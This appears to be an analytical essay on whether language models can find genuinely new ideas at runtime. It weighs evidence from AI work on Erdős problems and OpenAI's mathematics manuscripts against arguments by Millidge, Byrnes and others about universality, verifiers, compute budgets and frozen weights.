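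The failures are also hard to interpret. Astra completed two to five attempts at each of 56 other conjectures and resolved none. Even after five failures on the same problem, the chance of success per attempt could be as high as 45%. In some failed attempts, Astra may have found the right argument but been unable to formalize it. An OpenAI model's proof settling another Erdős problem earlier in 2026 was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

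A different system with a different budget soon solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI says that a single agent with a single prompt produced nearly all the results. If each group answers about one problem, the model solved around 9% of them.

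Outsiders can't yet confirm these figures. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI released neither its prompts nor the computing time for individual problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, considers the single-attempt claims unverified until others can run the model. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself. If so, the success rate would be a weaker guide to how well the model solves problems that people choose.

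The correctness of many results is also uncertain. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but some to contain serious errors. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant, and only one had been formally verified.

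A formal check can also leave the written argument untested. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, after a much larger search with many agents. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper doesn't match its Lean code. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution. If so, the result would stand, but the check wouldn't cover the explanation that mathematicians are trying to follow.

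Most of the searches described here had a fast and fairly dependable verifier, such as Lean, a numerical score or a game that shows when a level is complete. Their success is weaker evidence that similar searches would work in fields where checking is slow. OpenAI claimed in late October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the unpublished 1,147-page proof, and they want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Reviews like this would be too slow for a search that needs thousands of verdicts.

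## Where arguments about novelty at runtime confuse the two claims

The organisers of the Erdős test chose the problems, the verifier and the budget before any model started. People who argue about whether language models can have new ideas at runtime, meaning after training, often specify none of these. Some conclude from a theorem about expressive power that a model will find an idea, while others conclude from what a model learned from its training data that it never could.

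### From running any program to thinking of anything

The argument from universality is that a language model can think of anything, because a transformer with an unlimited scratchpad can run any program, and for any idea someone could write down, some program prints it. candiddevmike, a commenter on Hacker News, quoted a claim that transformers "can solve any problem" if they may write as many reasoning tokens as they need, and replied that people could do the same if they had as many generations as they needed.

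Under the usual idealisations, both premises hold. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) present their theorem as a result about expressiveness, and such theorems establish only that suitable weights or a suitable prompt exist. For the argument to work, this model would also have to write the right program itself, within the available budget. A patient person with pencil and paper can run any program by hand, but that doesn't show whether the person will work out how to build a fusion reactor.

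Some versions of the argument assume an unlimited network instead of an unlimited scratchpad. In an online debate about AI risk, one participant argued that a large enough network could run the algorithms people use to achieve their goals in a single forward pass (one run of the network, producing one token). The participant granted that no network would check every proof of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols that way, but added that fairly small networks already do well at what matters. The last remark is the useful one because measured performance is direct evidence about trained models, and universality adds nothing to that evidence.

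### From positive probability to availability

Another argument for the same conclusion is that softmax gives every permitted string a probability above zero, and people can write any idea as a string, so every idea is available to the model. Unless the argument requires a minimum probability, like the threshold that Wu and colleagues set in *The Invisible Leash?*, it applies equally well to a network with random weights.

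The argument also leaves out how the right hypothesis gets chosen. If a program printed all 2⁴⁰ candidates for the four-operation rule, the right one would be on the list, but picking it out would take 40 bits of information, as many as specifying the rule from scratch. In the puzzle, enough example lists can supply those bits with little effort. But if the candidates were scientific theories that each took years to test, the full list would be nearly useless.

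### From human text to its limits

Other arguments conclude that a model trained on human text can never go beyond it. Beren Millidge gives a careful version in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay he wrote at an AI safety company. It relies on a distinction between two ways of solving problems. Direct optimisation computes an answer to each new problem when it comes up, for example by searching through possible chess moves. Amortised optimisation learns a mapping from problems to solutions in advance and then applies it cheaply. In simplified notation, with x for a problem and y for an answer:

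Direct: y* = argmax_y score(x, y)

Amortised: φ* = argmin_φ Σᵢ loss(f_φ(xᵢ), yᵢ), and then y = f_φ*(x)

The direct method searches for the best y for each problem. The amortised method does most of its computation once, when it chooses the parameters φ that best fit a set of solved examples. A chess program that searches directly needs only the rules and a great deal of computation, while an amortised one must be trained on millions of games. With unlimited computation, the direct method finds the best answer, but the amortised method finds only the best prediction given its examples.

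Millidge applies this to the suggestion that people could ask a future GPT model for a textbook from 2100 on how to align AI. He assumes that training makes the model approximate the distribution of its corpus, and that a corpus from 2022 has no chance of containing such a textbook, though it does contain people's speculation about the solution. He concludes that a better approximation would bring the model no closer to the solution. The model could succeed only by generalising wrongly in a lucky way, which more capable models should do less often.

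A text's absence from the corpus doesn't make its probability under the model negligible, since nearly every paragraph a model writes is also absent from its corpus. The probability depends on how the network generalises, so the argument needs a further premise about that. For this prompt, Millidge's conclusion is plausible, because the 2022 texts presented as coming from 2100 were written by people who didn't know the answer, and a better imitator would write more convincing speculation. The conclusion is much less plausible for a prompt containing a theorem and a request for its proof, or for a model rewarded for correct answers during reinforcement learning. A general claim that models cannot go beyond published human text is also hard to reconcile with Astra's solutions to open Erdős problems.

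One commenter on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* objected that any learning task can count as modelling a distribution, and that a network could imitate correct alignment solutions too if it had a dataset of them. The commenter thought Millidge had mistaken a fact about how current networks generalise for a fact about machine learning in general. Another reader replied that Millidge did mean a difference in kind. A third pointed out that extra computation in reinforcement learning mostly goes into gathering new experience, so the dataset doesn't stay fixed.

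Millidge doesn't treat language models as purely amortised. The Conjecture essay describes chain-of-thought prompting as a way to elicit a very basic form of direct optimisation. His argument about the textbook is therefore strongest for a model that answers immediately, and extending it to one that searches, checks and revises would require a separate argument.

### From adaptation to escape

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may produce a network that searches while it runs, but they note that limited computing power must cap how far the search goes. Millidge writes that a direct optimiser with enough compute can depart arbitrarily far from its previous behaviour. It would be a mistake to combine these claims and conclude that a learned searcher escapes the limits of its training, and Hubinger and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

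The inference fails because training also shapes the search. It determines which candidates the model tries early and how it judges unfinished ones. In the game-playing system AlphaGo, one of Millidge's examples, a learned network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The rules of the game then provide exact feedback, so enough search can correct a bad suggestion. A model without such feedback may follow its own misjudgement however long it searches. By adapting, the model can find candidates that its training made improbable, but it needs more computation or help from feedback to do so.

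There is a separate dispute about whether a transformer can contain a powerful search at all. Millidge thinks a fixed-length forward pass makes this difficult, though a search could spread over many passes if each pass produces text for the next to use. One critic replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser requires, and that the space of networks without loops is large enough to contain surprises.

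### Byrnes on imitating a learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that this kind of runtime adaptation can't replace real learning. His essay *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) responds to people who expect longer contexts or better scratchpads to let language models keep learning. Byrnes defines "real" continual learning as an algorithm that permanently changes its own weights and grows more competent the longer it runs. His examples include AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, and the human brain. Such learners acquire new ways of understanding the world and work out things nobody has shown them. He writes that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a world expert.

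His main example is a deep Q network, which learns to play Atari games by trial and error. Suppose a transformer watches the network improve at the game Breakout over a million iterations and learns to predict its moves. The researchers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes expects that it won't keep improving over the next ten million moves to a level far beyond anything it saw, even if all those moves fit in its context. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

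1. The transformer's weights stay fixed while it plays.
2. To go on improving as the deep Q network would, it must reproduce the effect of millions of weight updates using only its activations, the temporary values inside the network.
3. No transformer can do this in practice.
4. So a transformer can imitate what a learner knows at some point, but not the long process of learning.

A table in the essay supports the third premise by comparing the transformer with Solomonoff induction on an imaginary computer of unlimited power.

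| | Solomonoff induction | Transformer trained to predict the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis space | all computable algorithms | one forward pass through any possible trained transformer |
| What it imitates | a deep Q network that updates its weights | a deep Q network that updates its weights |
| Where it converges | to the deep Q network itself | to the trained transformer whose forward pass comes closest |

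The table fits the theory well as a claim about single forward passes. A transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers, and a commenter added that a network with D layers can perform at most on the order of D steps of gradient descent. By that estimate, a hundred-layer network could perform at most on the order of a hundred steps, far fewer than a million updates.

But Byrnes adds in a footnote that replacing the single forward pass with 10,000 passes and a chain of thought "doesn't change anything". If the chain of thought were unlimited, this claim would contradict the universality theorems. A deep Q network and its update rule form an ordinary program, so some transformer can run it by writing every intermediate result into its chain of thought. The right-hand column of the table would then contain the learner.

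However, ten thousand passes is a bounded amount of computation, and the theorems don't guarantee that it is enough. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 16.6 bits, so 10,000 tokens carry at most about 166,000 bits. A learner with a million 16-bit weights has 16 million bits of weights, so the trace could record only about 1% of them. A trace of a million tokens could hold one complete copy of the weights, but a million updates would produce a million copies. The model therefore can't simulate the learner by writing out all the weights after every update in a trace of either length, but it may find a much shorter way to reproduce the learner's behaviour.

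Byrnes makes a bounded version of the claim. He writes that the only *practical* way to know what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run those steps. In the comments, he accepts that a language model can emulate a Turing machine through its context window, but says this lets it do anything only in a trivial sense. One reader suggested a network with an extremely large hidden state that accumulates information over a long sequence, much as training accumulates knowledge in weights. Byrnes agreed that, in principle, a recurrent network with a billion-dimensional hidden state could imitate the billion weights of another learner. He thought that training would never find such a network, and that running it would take many orders of magnitude more compute than running the learner directly. These objections concern learnability and compute, so a proof of expressive power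 would not refute them.

### A textbook on an unknown subject

The other part of the argument concerns ideas that are in the prompt but missing from the weights. Byrnes imagines training a language model on data without any linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, then putting textbooks on the subject in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the books or develop the subject further. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices, and he thinks this chain of ideas is too long for the model to work through in one forward pass. He argues that writing notes wouldn't help, because they only make the textbook longer, and the model still has to interpret the whole text in each new pass with the same weights.

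In the simulation of a Turing machine, each forward pass also starts afresh with unchanged weights, yet the trace can carry a computation of any length. Each token stores the result of a finished step, so the next step needs only a little work. Byrnes therefore needs the further premise that nobody can break understanding into steps that are each easy for the model to take from the text so far. That premise may be true of linear algebra, but it doesn't follow from the fixed number of layers.

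One commenter argued that a model that had worked out what a matrix does could write a clear explanation, which the early layers of later passes could process quickly. Byrnes replied that textbooks already contain such explanations, and that no text could explain eigenvectors within one forward pass to a model that had never seen any linear algebra. The commenter agreed that this would settle the matter if true, but thought a suitable text could plausibly exist for a near-future model. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, to produce several versions, and to notice when it hadn't understood. The process might be messy and very inefficient, as the human development of linear algebra was.

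The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this and that pretraining might not build the necessary circuits. By the end, the two disagreed mainly about what training could produce. Another reader found Byrnes convincing and thought fitting years of human concept formation into about ten serial steps would fail in practice. The same reader then wondered about letting the first layer read the last layer's output from the previous token. If that would be enough, a chain of thought might be too, although a token carries much less information than a layer's full output.

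Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, as Byrnes acknowledges. Someone else had proposed a similar test with angular momentum, and expected it to be costly because the researchers would have to remove every related passage from the training data. Byrnes instead points out, as indirect evidence, that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data and that language models struggle with unusual private codebases full of connected details. The spending shows that pretraining is an effective way to teach models concepts, but not that models can't learn them from context. The failures that Petty and colleagues found with large unfamiliar grammars are more relevant, though those models are now old and the grammars used only two simple kinds of rule.

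### Attempts at a counterexample

Some readers answered with experiments, including one who cited a network that had trained on the learning histories of another game-playing agent and then seemed to learn faster than its teacher. Byrnes pointed out that the network had probably seen the teacher's later, better play, so it could have copied good strategies without learning how to discover them. The reader admitted misreading the key graph. Byrnes proposed cutting off the training data while the teacher is still improving, then checking whether the imitator surpasses the teacher's best play in that data. This would be a cleaner test because copying alone couldn't produce that result.

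Another commenter reported training a small recurrent network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Training covered 50 steps, and the network kept learning up to step 100. If the result holds up, imitation can teach some learning procedures, and they can work beyond the trained length. But this strategy only has to track how often it tried each machine and how much each one paid, whereas Byrnes's argument is about learners that build up large amounts of connected knowledge.

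Another objection was that ten years ago, the same reasoning might have seemed to rule out a transformer doing eight hours of expert programming, including getting to know an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes answered that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks by combining familiar ideas, without learning anything new. He may be right, but if every success is labeled recombination after the fact, no success can count against his claim. The linear algebra experiment avoids this problem because it specifies the missing concepts in advance.

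Byrnes also says his argument doesn't imply that language models are stupid or that they cannot scale to superintelligence. In the essay, he takes no position on whether imitation explains most of what frontier models do, but in the comments he says he thinks it does. There he also extends the claim to models trained with RLVR. This extension doesn't follow from a table about imitation and depends mainly on his point about what is feasible in practice.

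He accepts that a system which regularly trains on its own reasoning would be doing real continual learning, because its weights change. But he doubts that this would let a closed system of language models absorb useful new concepts of its own. One critic expected such periodic training to be enough with only minor modifications. The claim in the essay's title therefore doesn't cover methods that update weights during a search, such as TTT-Discover, but these methods are relevant to the wider disagreement.

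### Human thinkers and their priors

The essay *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) argues that models with frozen weights can't learn from experience, so they are "trapped in their prior knowledge" and can't move far beyond it. It adds that nothing close to existing knowledge can be impressively novel. This last step is doubtful because familiar ideas can form a very unfamiliar combination. A store of 100,000 facts contains about five billion pairs, and nobody has considered most of them.

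The essay's own proposal relies on this. One model would look for connections between randomly chosen pairs of concepts, another would judge the results, and the system would store the best ones for later combinations. Judging an idea is often easier than producing it. Most combinations would be useless, and the essay suggests that the search could make a model up to about 20 times more expensive to use, so the limit is now cost. The puzzle that prompted the essay, why language models had produced no breakthroughs, is also out of date, at least for mathematics.

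*LLM Daydreaming* suggests that human insight may come from a similar background search. If so, people also depend on priors they didn't choose. Evolution, upbringing and education make some thoughts likely and others almost unthinkable. In a related comparison, Millidge notes that people mostly act on learned habits and plan deliberately when a problem is new and they have the energy. Searching from an inherited prior therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can't think of anything new, since the same reasoning would apply to people.

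Byrnes can reply that a person's prior changes during the search. Studying a problem for a year changes a mathematician's brain, while a frozen model stays the same and only its text grows longer. He also points out that people invented language, mathematics and science without anyone giving them the answers. This is a real difference from one session with a frozen model, but human science also took billions of people thousands of years, with new observations constantly coming in. Byrnes allows that future language models might match what a group of isolated human geniuses could do in one minute, but he objects to the claim that they could match what the group would do in a century.

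### What "already in the prior" leaves out

Because of softmax, a model gives every idea some positive probability before it starts reasoning. When it produces something surprising, a sceptic can therefore say that the idea was already in its prior, and conclude that models never think of anything new. Others can use the same fact to claim that models can think of anything. The fact supports neither conclusion, because it is equally true of the ideas a model finds and the ones it never finds.

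The sceptic's claim is more informative when it includes a number. A sceptic might say in advance that a model gives the four-operation rule a probability of at most 2^-40 per attempt. If the model then finds the rule within 1,000 independent attempts, either the sceptic was wrong or an event with a probability below one in a billion occurred. If the model was using feedback, the sceptic may have been right about the starting probability. A thousand blind attempts account for only about 10 of the 40 bits, so feedback, the prompt or the verifier must have supplied the other 30, and researchers can look for where each of them entered the search.

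Yue and colleagues made this claim testable by sampling base models hundreds of times on problems that the trained models had solved. The base models solved most of these problems but failed on a few. Sampling a model's first proposals, as described for the Erdős problems, would test the same claim for a new proof or theory.

### Which claim someone is making

Someone who says that a model can or can't have a new idea should first specify the weights. The theorems allow any weights that suit the task, but a user has one trained model. Byrnes's title claim concerns frozen weights, so it doesn't cover a system that retrains itself overnight. A commenter argued that a series of models learns from its deployments, because developers train each new version using what went wrong with the last. The same is true of a product such as ChatGPT over several years, though it may not be true of a single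 conversation.

The budget matters just as much. The universality theorems are relevant when the scratchpad is unlimited, but 10,000 tokens may be too few to record what the model would need to remember. A fair comparison with people should also state how many people are involved, how much time they have and what new observations they can access. Without those details, the same evidence can make a model look far more or far less inventive than a person.

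The verifier determines how many wrong ideas a search can generate and still succeed. A model that proves theorems can submit thousands of attempts to a proof checker, but most new concepts have no such test. When a reader compared a recent AI system with human mathematicians, Byrnes pointed out that the system relied on Lean to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without proof assistants. A model may therefore succeed with a perfect verifier even if it can't judge its own ideas. Without one, it may come up with the right idea but fail to recognize it.

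Finally, a test may require the model to propose the hypothesis or only to apply it. In the linear algebra experiment, the textbooks supply the basic concepts, and the difficult part is using them correctly. Byrnes also imagines sealing a data centre full of AI systems for the equivalent of a century, which would require the systems to invent the concepts themselves. A model that learned linear algebra from the textbooks would refute his prediction about context windows, but it might not have come up with the concept of a matrix without them.
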